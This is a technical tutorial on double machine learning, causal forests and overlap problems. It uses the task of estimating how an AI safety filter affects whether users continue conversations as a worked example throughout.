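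Groups in a usage log often overlap, since an account can be both new and owned by a business. The errors in their estimated effects are then related, and a band that treats them as independent is wider than necessary. Chernozhukov and Semenova (2017), in *Simultaneous Inference for Best Linear Predictor of the Conditional Average Treatment Effect*, proved that a weighted bootstrap gives the right joint distribution of these errors. The analyst gives each case a random weight drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1, recalculates all the group effects with these weights, and records the largest change in any group, measured in standard errors. After about a thousand repetitions, the 95th percentile of these largest changes replaces 1.96. The scores stay fixed, so the analyst doesn't need to retrain any models.

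The band remains valid even if the operator singles out the most striking group afterwards, as long as it covers every group the operator looked at. If the operator tried 200 groupings and built the band for only the 20 most interesting, it would be too narrow.

The same theory covers continuous features such as account age. An analyst can regress the scores on smooth functions of account age and draw a confidence band around the whole curve. Adding more functions makes the curve more flexible, but it also makes the rate condition stricter, so the nuisance models must be more accurate.

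### Individual-level effects

Regressing the scores on all the features, usually with another machine learning model, estimates individual-level effects. Kennedy (2020) calls this method the DR-learner in *Optimal Doubly Robust Estimation of Heterogeneous Causal Effects*. It trains the propensity model on one part of the data and the outcome models on a second, then regresses the scores on the features in a third. The parts can then swap roles so that each step uses all the data.

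To judge the result, Kennedy compares it with an oracle, the same final regression run on the true effect for every case, which no real analyst has. Up to constant factors, the DR-learner's mean squared error at x is at most

oracle error + (propensity model's error) × (outcome models' error),

where all the errors are mean squared errors at x. The nuisance models' errors multiply here too. They can even be somewhat larger than for an average effect, because individual-level effects are hard to estimate even for the oracle, and small extra errors matter less.

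One of his simulations shows why regressing scores can work better than subtracting one outcome model from the other. The outcome followed the same jagged curve with and without treatment, so the true effect was zero everywhere. Treatment was common on one side of the curve and rare on the other. The model for treated cases smoothed the curve too much where treated cases were rare, and the model for untreated cases smoothed it too little where untreated cases were rare. Subtracting one model from the other therefore produced a complicated pattern of effects that did not exist. Regressing the scores produced a nearly flat line.

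Individual-level effects still need caution. Knaus found that the DR-learner overfitted badly when he used the same data to train the final regression and to make its predictions. Even with separate data, it produced a few implausibly extreme effects, because the weights in the correction terms need not add up to 1 for each individual. Rescaling the weights to add up to 1 solved this problem. Confidence intervals are harder to get right, because the statistical theory for the final regression is much less developed than the theory for group means. For a decision such as exempting a type of account, it is safer to use individual-level effects to suggest groups, and then estimate their effects on data that wasn't used to suggest them.

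### The partially linear version

Chernozhukov and colleagues describe a second estimator that is also called double machine learning. It assumes that the outcome is θD + g(x) plus noise. The features can affect the outcome in any way, but the safeguard changes it by the same amount θ for everybody. The analyst uses the features alone to predict the outcome, ℓ(x), and the treatment, e(x). Subtracting the predictions from the actual values gives the residuals Y − ℓ(x) and D − e(x). The estimate of θ is the slope from regressing the outcome residuals on the treatment residuals.

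If the effect actually varies, written τ(x), the slope is a weighted average. The outcome is then μ0(x) + τ(x)D plus noise, and the prediction that ignores treatment is ℓ(x) = μ0(x) + τ(x)e(x). Subtracting one from the other leaves

Y − ℓ(x) = τ(x)(D − e(x)) + noise.

The slope is the mean product of the two residuals divided by the mean square of D − e(x). Among cases with features x, that mean square is e(x)(1 − e(x)), the variance of a yes-or-no event with probability e(x). The slope is therefore

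E[e(x)(1 − e(x)) τ(x)] / E[e(x)(1 − e(x))],

where E means the average over all cases. The weights are largest where treatment is a coin flip and fall to zero where it is certain.

In the 1,000-conversation example, e(x)(1 − e(x)) is 0.0475 for low-risk conversations and 0.09 for high-risk ones. Multiplying these values by each group's share of the log gives 0.038 and 0.018. High-risk conversations therefore get 32% of the weight, although they make up 20% of the log, and the estimate is 0.68 × (−2) + 0.32 × (−17), or about −6.8 points. The average effect is −5.0 points and the effect on the treated is −14.3, and more data would not bring the estimate closer to either.

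The weights also make comparisons misleading. Suppose the company tightens the filter until it fires on 99.9% of high-risk conversations, while users react exactly as before. High-risk conversations then have almost no weight, so the estimate moves from −6.8 to −2.1, and an operator might wrongly conclude that the stricter filter annoys users less. For the two groups of accounts described earlier, with 5% and 50% high-risk conversations, the partially linear version would exaggerate the difference, giving −3.4 and −11.8 points instead of −2.75 and −9.5.

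The two versions show a similar gap on real data. Chernozhukov and colleagues estimated how much eligibility for a 401(k), an American workplace pension, increases a household's financial assets. With random forests and five folds, the estimate was $8,105 using the doubly robust score and $9,247 using the partially linear version. The partially linear estimate was higher with every type of model they tried. The gap is about one standard error, but both estimates come from the same households, so unequal weights are a likely explanation. The two versions almost agreed in an experiment that offered unemployed people a cash bonus for finding work. This fits the theory, because everyone had the same chance of getting the offer and so had equal weight.

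The partially linear version is also more sensitive to errors in the propensity model. Its rate condition includes the square of the propensity error, so a good outcome model cannot compensate for a bad propensity model. *Dynamic Causal Effects in a Nonlinear World* (2024) shows that this version is doubly robust if the effect is constant, but requires a correct propensity model if effects vary.

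*Demystifying and avoiding the OLS "weighting problem"* (2024) argues that this weighted average is seldom what anyone wants to know. For most decisions about safeguards that is correct, since an operator rarely has a reason to care about conversations in proportion to e(x)(1 − e(x)). But the weighted average does have some legitimate uses:

- If the effect is about the same for everyone, or every case has about the same propensity, the weights make little difference.
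- If the operator only wants to know whether the filter drives users away at all, the sign may be enough. The weights are never negative, so a filter that lowers continuation in every kind of conversation can't appear to raise it.
- If the operator is thinking of moving the filter's threshold slightly, borderline conversations matter most, and they get the most weight.
- If overlap is poor, the average effect may be out of reach. *Contamination Bias in Linear Regressions* (2021) shows that regression weights pick out the weighted average that is easiest to estimate precisely, under the simplifying assumption that outcomes are equally noisy for all cases.

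In the example, precision improves only slightly, with a standard error of about 6.5 points instead of 6.7. Readers of a "double machine learning" estimate of a safeguard's effect should check which version produced it. Fuhr and colleagues and *Measurement Error and Nonlinear Confounding* both focus on the partially linear version, so their advice on choosing models only partly applies to group effects.

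## How do causal forests estimate an effect for each group?

Double machine learning estimates the effect for any group an analyst names, but it gives little help in choosing the groups. Causal forests help more, because their trees search the log for groups with different effects. A single tree is easy to understand but unreliable, and most of the refinements below correct one of its faults.

### Growing one tree

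A tree begins with all the cases together. The algorithm tries every feature and cut-off, such as accounts younger or older than 30 days, and estimates the effect on each side by comparing treated with untreated cases. It keeps the split with the highest value of

(n_L n_R / n) (τ̂_L − τ̂_R)²,

where n_L and n_R are the numbers of cases on the left and right, n is their total, and τ̂_L and τ̂_R are the two estimated effects. It then splits each side in the same way until the sets are too small to divide. These final sets are the tree's leaves, and the estimated effect for any case is the difference between treated and untreated cases in its leaf.

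Suppose the filter had fired at random, with 50% probability, in each of the log's 1,000 conversations. A split on risk level would separate effects of −2 and −17 points and score 800 × 200 / 1,000 × 0.15² = 3.6, plus whatever chance adds. A feature unrelated to the effect scores about 1 on average, by chance, but real logs contain many such features. The best of 100 irrelevant yes-or-no features would typically score around 7, so the tree would split on it instead of on risk level. If that feature divided the log in half, the tree would estimate effects about 17 points apart in two halves with the same true effect.

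### Honesty

An honest tree uses one set of cases to choose the splits and another to estimate the effects in the leaves. In the example, the second set was not used to choose the irrelevant feature, so any difference it showed between the halves would be new random error. The split is still useless, but choosing it no longer inflates the estimated difference between the halves.

Using separate cases to choose splits and to estimate effects leaves fewer cases for each job. The two main kinds of causal forest divide the cases differently. Athey, Tibshirani and Wager's generalized random forest draws a new subsample for every tree and halves it, so a conversation helps choose splits in some trees and estimate effects in others. Lechner's modified causal forest divides the log in half once, then uses one half to choose splits and the other to estimate effects in every tree.

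In Lechner and Mareckova's comparison, the generalized random forest can use every case for estimation, but only about a quarter of its trees help determine how much each case counts, because its method for standard errors halves the data once more. The modified causal forest estimates effects from only half the cases, but every tree contributes. An analyst who doesn't need confidence intervals can run the modified causal forest twice, swapping the halves, and average the results to recover much of the lost precision.

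### From trees to weights

A single tree has hard boundaries, so an account aged 29 days may get a very different estimate from one aged 31 days, and a slightly different log might have put the boundary elsewhere. A forest grows a thousand or more trees on random subsamples and considers only a random selection of features at each split. The boundaries therefore differ from tree to tree, and averaging over the trees smooths them out.

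To estimate the effect for cases with features x, the generalized random forest gives each case i in the log a weight, w_i(x). If case i falls in the same leaf as x in a tree, its score for that tree is 1 divided by the number of cases in the leaf. Otherwise, its score is 0. Its weight is its average score over all trees. Suppose there are three trees, and x falls in leaves of 4, 5 and 10 cases. A case that is in the first two leaves but not the third gets a weight of (1/4 + 1/5 + 0) / 3 = 0.15. The weights of all the cases add up to 1.

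These weights define which cases count as similar. Features that the trees seldom split on have little effect on the weights, whereas a simple matching method might treat every feature as equally important. If account age changes how users react to refusals but time of day does not, conversations from accounts of similar age get large weights regardless of the hour.

The generalized random forest then estimates the effect at x as the slope of a weighted regression:

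τ̂(x) = Σ w_i(x) (D_i − D̄)(Y_i − Ȳ) / Σ w_i(x) (D_i − D̄)²,

where D̄ and Ȳ are weighted means. With D coded as 0 or 1, the slope is simply the weighted share of treated users who continue minus the weighted share of untreated users who do.

### Residualising

The trees described so far assume that the safeguard was assigned at random. When it wasn't, the splitting rule itself goes wrong. Lechner and Mareckova (2022), in *Modified Causal Forest*, point out that choosing the splits with the largest differences in estimated effects is justified only when there is no selection bias, which is seldom true of a tree's early splits.

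Suppose the filter lowers continuation by exactly 5 points for everyone in the two groups of accounts from earlier, which have 5% and 50% high-risk conversations. Treated and untreated users would still differ by 19 points in the first group and 31 in the second, because the filter fires mostly on high-risk conversations and the groups have different shares of them. A tree would split on this 12-point gap as if it were a difference in effects.

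Residualising removes the false difference. The forest uses the residuals Y − ℓ(x) and D − e(x), as in the partially linear version of double machine learning. If the effect is −5 for everybody and the predictions are right, the slope of the first residual on the second is −5 in both groups of accounts, so only noise could lead the tree to separate them.

The uneven weights of the partially linear version matter less here, because the forest applies it only to cases close to x, which should have similar effects. For a rare kind of user, there are few close cases, so the forest also uses less similar ones, and the weighting can again distort the estimate.

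Random forests offer an alternative to cross-fitting that takes less computation. Each tree trains on only part of the log, so the analyst can predict a case by averaging the predictions of the trees that were not trained on it. The R package for generalized random forests, grf, uses these out-of-bag predictions by default, and they require only one forest for the outcome and one for the treatment. Lechner and Mareckova object that out-of-bag predictions do not achieve the full separation of training and prediction data that the theory requires.

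In their simulations, they first residualised the outcome with five-fold cross-fitting and then ran grf as usual. With strong selection and 2,500 cases, this cut the bias in the average effect from 0.28 to 0.09, where the true effect was about 1. They recommend that all grf users do the same. However, grf still residualised the outcome out-of-bag afterwards, so they were comparing one round of residualising with two. Part of the gain may come from the second round removing confounding that the first left behind. The extra step also made the bias worse when the individual-level effects followed a quadratic curve, changing it from 0.03 to −0.21, possibly because the forest used for residualising fitted the outcome badly.

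Cross-fitting has a further advantage for usage logs because the analyst can keep all of a user's conversations in one fold. An out-of-bag prediction uses only trees that were not trained on the conversation in question, but those trees may have been trained on the same user's other conversations. The grf package accepts predictions made outside it, so the analyst can use cross-fitted predictions of both the outcome and the treatment.

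### Group effects from the generalized random forest

A causal forest estimates an effect for every case. To get a group's effect, the grf package doesn't simply average these estimates. It calculates a doubly robust score for each case in the group and averages the scores, exactly as double machine learning does.

The score needs predictions of the outcome with and without the safeguard, which the forest has not produced directly. The package works them out from what it has:

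μ̂0(x) = ℓ̂(x) − ê(x) τ̂(x) and μ̂1(x) = μ̂0(x) + τ̂(x).

Because these formulas use ê, a bad propensity model also makes the outcome predictions worse. The score is therefore only partly doubly robust. Lechner and Mareckova show that the estimated average effect is still consistent if the propensities are right and everything else is wrong, but not if only the propensities are wrong.

The damage is usually small. If ℓ̂ and τ̂ are exactly right, substituting them into the score shows that its mean at x is

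τ(x) [1 − (e − ê)² / (ê (1 − ê))].

Errors in the predicted propensity pull the estimate towards zero, but they enter the formula squared, so small errors have little effect. The high-risk conversations have a true propensity of 0.90 and a true effect of −17 points. A predicted propensity of 0.88 changes the estimate by less than 0.1 points, while a prediction of 0.80 changes it to −15.9.

For group effects, the generalized random forest is therefore a form of double machine learning with a particular choice of nuisance models. The contrast between the two families is partly a matter of naming. For example, the Python library EconML has an estimator called CausalForestDML, which cross-fits the treatment and outcome predictions and then grows a causal forest on the residuals. If "causal forests" and "double machine learning" give different group effects in a study, the first things to check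 are which nuisance models each used and whether both were cross-fitted. The main difference is in individual-level effects, which double machine learning estimates by regressing scores on the features and causal forests estimate by comparing similar cases.

### The modified causal forest

The modified causal forest departs further from double machine learning. It deals with selection mainly through the way it chooses splits.

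Its splitting rule aims to minimise the mean squared error of the estimated effect. An effect is the difference between two predictions, one for treated cases and one for untreated cases, so its error is

MSE₁ + MSE₀ − 2 MCE.

The first two terms are the mean squared errors of the two predictions, and MCE is the mean product of their errors. The last term matters because shared errors cancel. If both predictions are 5 points too high, their difference is still right.

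Estimating MCE requires the outcomes of the same conversation with and without treatment, but the log has only one of them. The algorithm therefore matches each treated conversation to the most similar untreated one and uses that conversation's outcome in place of the missing one. It does the same for each untreated conversation. Lechner and Mareckova's 2022 simulations suggest that the rule that uses MCE gives similar results to the usual rule when treatment is randomized, but can do considerably better when there is selection into treatment.

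The algorithm also adds a penalty that favours splits which predict treatment. For a safeguard that either applies or does not, the penalty is

λ [1 − (e_L − e_R)²],

where e_L and e_R are the shares of treated cases on the two sides. In the original 1,000-conversation log, the filter fires on 5% of low-risk and 90% of high-risk conversations. A split on risk level would have a penalty of 0.28λ, compared with the full λ for a split on a feature unrelated to the filter. The forest therefore tends to separate the risk levels early, even if users at both levels react identically.

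Separating cases with different propensities makes the plain difference between treated and untreated cases within a leaf close to a fair comparison. In the 2022 simulations, the penalty could reduce selection bias drastically. But splits used to predict treatment are not available for finding differences in effects. A higher λ generally means less bias and more variance. In their 2025 simulations, Lechner and Mareckova set λ to the variance of the outcome, which they admit is ad hoc, but the choice hardly mattered once they residualised the outcome.

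Each group's effect is then the average of its members' individual-level effects. The other two methods don't guarantee this, so an operator might get conflicting advice about the same users.

| | Individual-level effects | Group effects |
|---|---|---|
| Double machine learning | Regress the scores on all features | Average the scores |
| Generalized random forest | Weighted slope among similar cases | Average the scores |
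| Modified causal forest | Weighted difference between treated and untreated cases | Average the individual-level effects |

### Many small groups

The last column of the table matters most when an operator wants effects for many groups. A score average uses only the group's own cases, so its variance is inversely proportional to the group's size. Dividing every group into four equal parts therefore doubles the standard errors. The modified causal forest can also use cases from outside the group, because a leaf containing one group's members often contains similar members of other groups. Lechner and Mareckova conclude that the variance of its estimates is stable however many groups there are.

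Their simulations fit this well. With 2,500 cases and no selection, going from 5 groups to 40 raised the standard deviation of the double machine learning estimates from 0.094 to 0.268, almost exactly the factor of √8 expected in theory. That of the modified causal forest estimates rose only from 0.091 to 0.096.

Borrowing from accounts in other groups biases the modified causal forest's estimates. Suppose professionals have an effect of −10 points, similar accounts in other groups have an effect of −4, and 40% of the weight falls on those other accounts. The estimate for professionals would then be −7.6, and its standard error would not reflect this bias. With 40 groups, the modified causal forest's 95% intervals contained the true effect 82% of the time, compared with 94% for double machine learning. Even with five groups, the modified causal forest's figure was only 83%. Most of the misses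 came from the groups with the smallest true effects. Borrowing pulls the estimates for unusual groups towards those for ordinary ones, which is a problem for an operator looking for exceptions.

The variance may not be this stable everywhere, for two reasons. First, the simulated groups were slices of one continuous feature, so neighbouring groups had similar effects and data from one could help estimate the effect in another. Business customers and students may have much less in common. Second, Lechner and Mareckova's proof that the group estimates are asymptotically normal relies on every tree eventually splitting on the group label. Once that happens, each group's estimate gives no weight to data from outside the group, so its variance must depend on the group's size. The advantage is therefore limited to logs too small for the trees to separate all the groups, which is when operators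 most need it.

### When are the confidence intervals valid?

The theory of the doubly robust score covers the generalized random forest's estimates of averages and group effects, but individual-level effects need a separate theory. Athey, Tibshirani and Wager proved that, under suitable conditions, the estimate at a fixed x is approximately normal in large samples, so the usual interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side is valid. To estimate the standard error, grf grows its trees in small batches, each on a random half of the data, and measures how much the estimates vary between batches.

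Lechner and Mareckova prove normality for the modified causal forest at all three levels. The main conditions are:

- The trees are honest, and every feature has some minimum chance of being used at each split.
- Propensities stay a fixed distance away from 0 and 1.
- Expected outcomes change gradually with the features, without sudden jumps.
- The features are independent of one another and uniformly distributed.
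- Each split sends at least a share α of the treated cases, and of the untreated cases, to each side.

The last condition is much stricter than it looks. The proof requires

((p + 2) / p) × log(1 − α) / log(α) > 1,

where p is the number of features. With 20 features, α must be at least 0.48, so every split would have to divide the cases almost in half. With the 1,025 numbers that Kireyev uses to describe each prompt, it must be above 0.499. Such a forest could hardly adapt to the data at all. Lechner and Mareckova call their bound conservative and advise using smaller values in practice, which is sensible, but the theorem does not cover forests grown that way. Features in a usage log are not independent either, since older accounts tend to have more past violations, for example.

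The standard errors have less theoretical support than the normality result. The modified causal forest calculates them from its weights, but Lechner and Mareckova leave it to later work to establish the exact conditions under which this gives valid confidence intervals.

Normality also holds only at one x at a time, so neither theorem provides a joint confidence band covering the thousands of individual-level intervals an operator might scan.

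### Good on average, wrong in places

Requiring balanced splits matters a great deal. *Accuracy Limits of Causal Trees for Individualized Treatment Effects* (Cattaneo, Klusowski and Yu, 2026) studies single trees grown without this requirement, under conditions that should make estimation easy: a coin flip decides treatment, the effect is the same for everybody, and the noise is well behaved.

They prove that for any b between 0 and 1, the tree's largest local error is at least of order n^(−b/2), with a probability that does not vanish as the number of cases n grows. Because b can be arbitrarily close to 0, this error can shrink more slowly than any power of n. By comparison, the error of a simple average over all the cases shrinks like n^(−1/2).

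Very uneven splits cause this. When the effect is the same for everybody, splits differ in score only by chance, and the highest-scoring split is often near an edge. Moving a cut-off from the 10th newest account to the 20th doubles the number of cases on that side and could completely change its estimated effect, whereas moving it from the 1,000th to the 1,010th changes almost nothing. Cut-offs near the edges therefore have many more chances to score highly by luck. With a million conversations and b = 1/4, the small side has about 32 cases, and the standard error of its estimated effect is roughly 18 points if half of users continue.

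Honesty barely helps, because the fresh data it gives the tiny leaf still contains very few cases. In the theorem, honesty removes a factor of √(log log n), which is about 1.6 for a million cases.

Yet the same trees do well on average. For an honest tree with K levels of splits, Cattaneo and colleagues prove that the mean squared error over all cases is at most a constant times 2^K (log n)^5 / n, which falls almost as fast as 1/n if K is fixed. Both results can hold because tiny leaves contain few cases. If an estimate is 30 points off for 10 conversations out of 100,000 and exactly right for the rest, the root mean squared error is only 0.3 points. An operator who checked only the average error could judge such a tree accurate and then use it to make decisions about those 10 conversations.

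In simulations with 1,000 cases and two features, Cattaneo and colleagues found that errors were smallest in the middle of the features' range and larger towards the edges, and that they grew as the trees got deeper. In a usage log, the edges are the newest accounts, the heaviest users and those with the most violations. Safeguards often target these accounts.

The theorem is about single trees whose leaves may be as small as one case, so it does not prove that forests fail in the same way. Averaging many trees should dilute the effect of an unlucky split, and software usually restricts splits. For example, grf requires each side of a split to get at least 5% of the cases by default. Cattaneo and colleagues reply that a fixed minimum leaf size, such as five cases, is not enough, because the minimum would have to grow with the size of the log. Larger leaves also blur real differences between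 users. It is still unknown whether confidence intervals from forests are valid without a balance requirement, so an estimate for an unusual individual account deserves much less trust than its interval suggests.

### Checking the differences on held-out data

A forest's estimates vary from case to case even if the true effect is the same for everybody. A wide spread of individual-level effects is therefore no evidence that users really differ. The best check is to see whether the forest's predictions hold up on data it has never seen:

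1. Divide the accounts, not the conversations, at random into two halves, and grow the forest on one half.
2. Use the forest to predict an effect for each case in the other half, and sort those cases into groups from the most to the least affected.
3. Calculate doubly robust scores for the held-out cases, with nuisance models cross-fitted within that half, and average the scores in each group.

Suppose the held-out half has 50,000 conversations, and the forest predicts a mean effect of −12 points for the 25,000 with the strongest predicted effects and −2 for the rest. The held-out scores in these two groups average −7.5 and −5.5. If the scores are as noisy as those in the worked example, each average has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the 2-point difference has a standard error of about 1.9. The forest predicted a 10-point difference, but the held-out difference is too small relative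 to its standard error to show that the effects differ between the groups.

Regressing the held-out scores on the predicted effects uses more of the information than comparing two groups. A slope of 1 means the predicted differences are about the right size, while a slope of 0 means they don't reflect real differences. In the example, the two averages imply a slope of 0.2, so if the difference exists, the forest exaggerated it about fivefold.

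Like cross-fitting, the check is worth repeating with several random divisions. An operator who plans to act on the result could also hold out the most recent weeks instead of a random half, to test whether the differences persist as the safeguard and its users change. If the differences don't appear in those weeks, they may never have been real, or they may have since disappeared.

A weak result does not prove that all users react alike, because the held-out half may be too small to show a modest difference. A strong result can also mislead if the log omits a confounder that affects new accounts more than old ones. Both halves then contain the same bias, so a false difference between new and old accounts will pass the check.

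## Why does strong selection make both methods less accurate?

A good filter fires on nearly every dangerous request and on very few harmless ones. Propensities are then close to 0 or 1, and the log contains few of the conversations needed to estimate what would have happened otherwise, such as dangerous requests that the filter missed. In double machine learning, the doubly robust score becomes noisy and gives less protection against errors in its models. A causal forest can produce a stable estimate that looks precise but is based on the wrong conversations.

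### How much of an outcome error is left

Suppose the outcome model overestimates the continuation rate without the filter by δ for some kind of conversation. The doubly robust score uses the untreated conversations to correct this. Its bias formula, rearranged, gives the error left in the untreated mean:

δ [1 − (1 − e)/(1 − ê)].

If ê is too low, the untreated conversations get too little weight and the score removes only part of the error. The table shows the result when the outcome model is 10 points too high and the estimated propensity is 10 points too low:

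| True propensity e | Estimate ê | Outcome error left, in points | Variance factor 1/(1 − e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 0.98 | 0.88 | 8.3 | 50 |

The two models are equally wrong in every row, but the resulting error is five times as large in the last row as in the first. When the true propensity is 0.98, each untreated conversation should represent 50 conversations, but an estimate of 0.88 makes it represent only about eight.

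Overestimating the propensity can do even more damage. If the true value is 0.98 and the estimate is 0.99, the correction is twice as large as it should be, so an error of +10 points becomes −10. An estimate of 0.995 turns the same +10 into −30, though few analysts would worry about a propensity model that was 1.5 points off.

### Why the variance grows

The last column of the table shows how much the scarcity of untreated cases increases the variance of the untreated mean, compared with seeing every conversation without the filter. If 30% of users would continue, the standard error of that mean with 1,000 conversations is 2.0 percentage points at a propensity of 0.5, 4.6 at 0.9 and 10.2 at 0.98.

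Better models cannot remove this problem. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates*, discuss a lower limit on the large-sample variance of any well-behaved estimator of the average effect that assumes no particular form for the outcomes. With N cases, the limit is

(1/N) E[σ₁²(x)/e(x) + σ₀²(x)/(1 − e(x)) + (τ(x) − τ)²],

where σ₁² and σ₀² are the variances of the outcome with and without treatment among cases with features x, and τ is the average effect. The propensities appear in the denominators, so a few cases with extreme values can dominate the total.

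Yang, Thomas and Li (2026), in *Demystify Doubly-Robust Estimation*, simulated data sets of 500 cases with a true effect of 1. They measured the doubly robust estimator's root mean squared error, which combines bias and variance into the typical error of an estimate from a single data set. When 10% of cases were treated and both models had the correct form, this error was 0.24 with good overlap and 2.31 with poor overlap. With 40% treated, it rose from 0.11 to 0.47.

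They then gave the estimator a correct propensity model and a wrong outcome model. With 40% treated and poor overlap, the mean error over 10,000 simulated data sets was only −0.07, consistent with double robustness. But the root mean squared error was 2.11, about twice that of the same wrong outcome model used alone. An operator has only one log, so its estimate could be far off even though the errors nearly cancel over thousands of data sets. Yang and colleagues found that the outcome model mattered more than the propensity model, and that the difference grew as overlap worsened. For a highly selective filter, it therefore makes sense to put most of the modelling effort into predicting what users do when the filter does not fire.

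### Forests run out of comparisons

A leaf can give an estimate only if it contains both treated and untreated cases. Lechner and Mareckova point out that splitting therefore stops earlier when selection is stronger. If each leaf must contain at least five untreated conversations, 1,000 similar conversations can be split into at most 100 leaves at a propensity of 0.5, 20 at 0.9 and four at 0.98. Four leaves are too few to separate users by topic, account age and past violations, so unlike users end up in the same leaf.

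Suppose one leaf holds two kinds of conversation, 500 of each. For the riskier kind, the filter fires 98% of the time, and 20% of users would continue without it. For the other kind, it fires half the time, and 50% would continue without it. The filter lowers continuation by 5 percentage points in both. The riskier kind makes up 490 of the 740 treated conversations but only 10 of the 260 untreated ones. The continuation rate is therefore 25.1% for treated users and 48.8% for untreated users, so the leaf's estimate of the effect is −23.7 points.

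The standard error of this estimate is only 3.5 points, which gives a 95% interval from about −31 to −17. Splitting the leaf would have left the riskier kind with 10 untreated conversations and a standard error of nearly 13 points. That estimate would be too imprecise for most decisions, but it would not be biased.

The confidence interval does not account for this error because a standard error measures how much an estimate would vary from one log to another. Other logs from the same filter would produce a similar mixture in the leaf, and therefore a similar error. More conversations narrow the interval around the wrong value until there are enough untreated cases for the tree to split again.

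The modified causal forest's penalty favours splits that separate these two kinds of conversation. But the algorithm first rules out any split that leaves too few treated or untreated cases on either side, so the penalty cannot help once too few untreated cases remain.

The generalized random forest uses residualising, which removes the false difference if its predictions are right, but the forest still relies on unlike cases. Within a leaf, the residualised estimate weights cases by e(x)(1 − e(x)), which is 0.0196 for the riskier kind and 0.25 for the other. If the true effects were −17 points for the riskier kind and −2 for the other, the leaf would give −3.1 for everyone in it, so the filter would appear to have little effect on the users it stops most often.

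The generalized random forest estimates group effects by averaging doubly robust scores, so it also has the problems described above. A forest avoids extreme weights only if the final estimate comes from the forest's own comparisons, as in the modified causal forest.

### More text features, less overlap

Analysts worried about confounding will want to record more about each conversation. D'Amour and colleagues show that this makes overlap harder to achieve, because each extra feature may help predict who was treated.

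The Kullback–Leibler divergence is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. If half of all cases are treated and every propensity lies between 0.05 and 0.95, the divergence between the features of treated and untreated cases cannot exceed 2.65, however many features there are. Each of the 1,025 numbers in Kireyev's prompt descriptions could therefore add only about 0.0026 to the divergence on average, beyond what the others contribute. A yes-or-no feature adds that much if it is present in 50% of untreated conversations and 53.6% of treated ones. Many features of a prompt surely differ by more than that between refused and answered requests, although features that overlap in meaning add less together than they would separately.

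D'Amour and colleagues also derive a quick check. If all propensities lie between 0.05 and 0.95, no model can predict treatment with more than 95% accuracy. If a model is 99% accurate on new conversations, at most 20% of conversations can have propensities in that range. A filter that fires on 1% of traffic fails this check, because guessing "not treated" every time is 99% accurate. Failing the check matters less for estimating the effect on the treated.

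Text is especially difficult to adjust for because the safeguard classifier uses the same text as the analyst. A crude summary of the prompt may miss confounders, while a detailed one may let the propensity model predict the classifier's decision almost exactly. Irrelevant words can also reduce overlap. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) simulated a treatment that depended on one hidden confounder, with good overlap. When the analysis replaced that confounder with a large set of text features, treated and untreated cases overlapped less and some weights became extreme, which made the effect much harder to estimate even though it was still identifiable.

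Overlap can hold even when there are many features. If the safeguard responds only to a few features or to one summary score, overlap in those features or that score implies overlap in the full set. Overlap still fails under a deterministic rule, such as a classifier that always fires above a fixed score.

### Keeping only what predicts the outcome

Suppose a filter fires whenever a prompt contains the word "exploit". Every propensity is 0 or 1 given the full text. But if the word doesn't affect whether users continue, the analyst can ignore it and compare prompts on the same topic. If 60% of prompts about a software flaw contain the word, the propensity given that topic is 0.6.

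Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, developed a method for doing this without having to find the irrelevant words by hand:

1. A language model reads the text and predicts the outcome with and without treatment.
2. A second model estimates the propensity from those two predictions alone.
3. The predictions and the propensity go into the doubly robust score for the effect on the treated.

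Gui and Veitch tested the new method on 10,685 Amazon reviews, with a five-star rating as the treatment and simulated outcomes. When they used the outcome predictions alone, their 95% intervals contained the true effect in at most 2% of runs. The new method raised this to between 57% and 87%, depending on the setting. It also reduced the bias in seven of eight settings, in one case from 0.376 to 0.059. The intervals were still too narrow, and Gui and Veitch suspect this is because the outcome predictions were not accurate enough.

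Their treatment is part of the text, so they had to estimate a narrower effect that holds some other parts of the text fixed. A safeguard acts after the user has written the prompt, so an analyst would not need to narrow the effect in this way.

The method works only if the discarded text is irrelevant to the outcome, and it may be impossible to check this from the log. If the filter always fires on "exploit", no untreated conversation contains the word. People who use it may be more determined than people who write "proof of concept", and ignoring the word would then bring back the confounding.

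Clivio, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) describe this tradeoff in *Deconfounding Scores and Representation Learning for Causal Effect Estimation with Weak Overlap*. To measure poor overlap, they take each untreated case and divide how common that kind of case is among treated cases by how common it is among untreated cases. They then square these ratios and average them over the untreated cases. The result is 1 if the two groups have the same mix of cases, and about 26 in the example of 1,000 conversations. The 780 untreated conversations therefore give only about as much information as 30 well-matched ones for estimating what treated users would have done without the filter.

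Clivio and colleagues prove that summarising the features never makes overlap worse, and that a summary which keeps all the information about the untreated outcome introduces no bias. Otherwise, the bias is at most

√(variation in the predicted outcome that the summary loses) × √(improvement in overlap).

A large improvement in overlap should therefore make an analyst check what the summary has thrown away.

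### Remedies and the questions they answer

Before choosing a remedy, an analyst should plot the estimated propensities of treated and untreated cases to see how much they overlap. In *Three Routes to One Answer*, Karim (2026) analyzes data on 1,566 smokers, with estimated propensities from 0.044 to 0.759. Six doubly robust estimates of the weight gained from quitting all fell between 3.32 and 3.39 kg, but the estimators disagreed sharply in job-training data with poor overlap. In simulations from *Toward a practical handbook for choosing among causal inference methods* (2026), almost every method performed poorly when overlap was low, even with correctly specified models. Karim also warns that an overfitted propensity model can make overlap look worse than it is, so a simpler model is worth trying first.

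Some remedies keep the original question and others replace it. In the example of 1,000 conversations, the filter's effects are −2 points for low-risk conversations and −17 for high-risk ones. With perfect models and unlimited data, the remedies would give:

| Remedy | Estimate, in points |
|---|---|
| Normalised weights | −5.0 |
| Clipping propensities at 0.025 and 0.975 | −5.0 |
| Automatic debiasing | −5.0 |
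| Overlap weights | −6.8 |
| Trimming to propensities from 0.1 to 0.9 | −17.0 |

Normalising rescales the weights in the correction terms so that they add up to 1 in each treatment group. Suppose 100 conversations each have a propensity of 0.98, and the outcome model's predictions are 10 points too high. On average, two conversations are untreated, and weighting each by 50 removes the error exactly. If four happen to be untreated, the ordinary score subtracts 20 points instead of 10. Normalising halves the four weights, which brings the correction back to 10. It is a sensible default because it has little downside and still estimates the same effect. But it cannot help if there are no untreated cases, or if the weights are wrong relative to one another.

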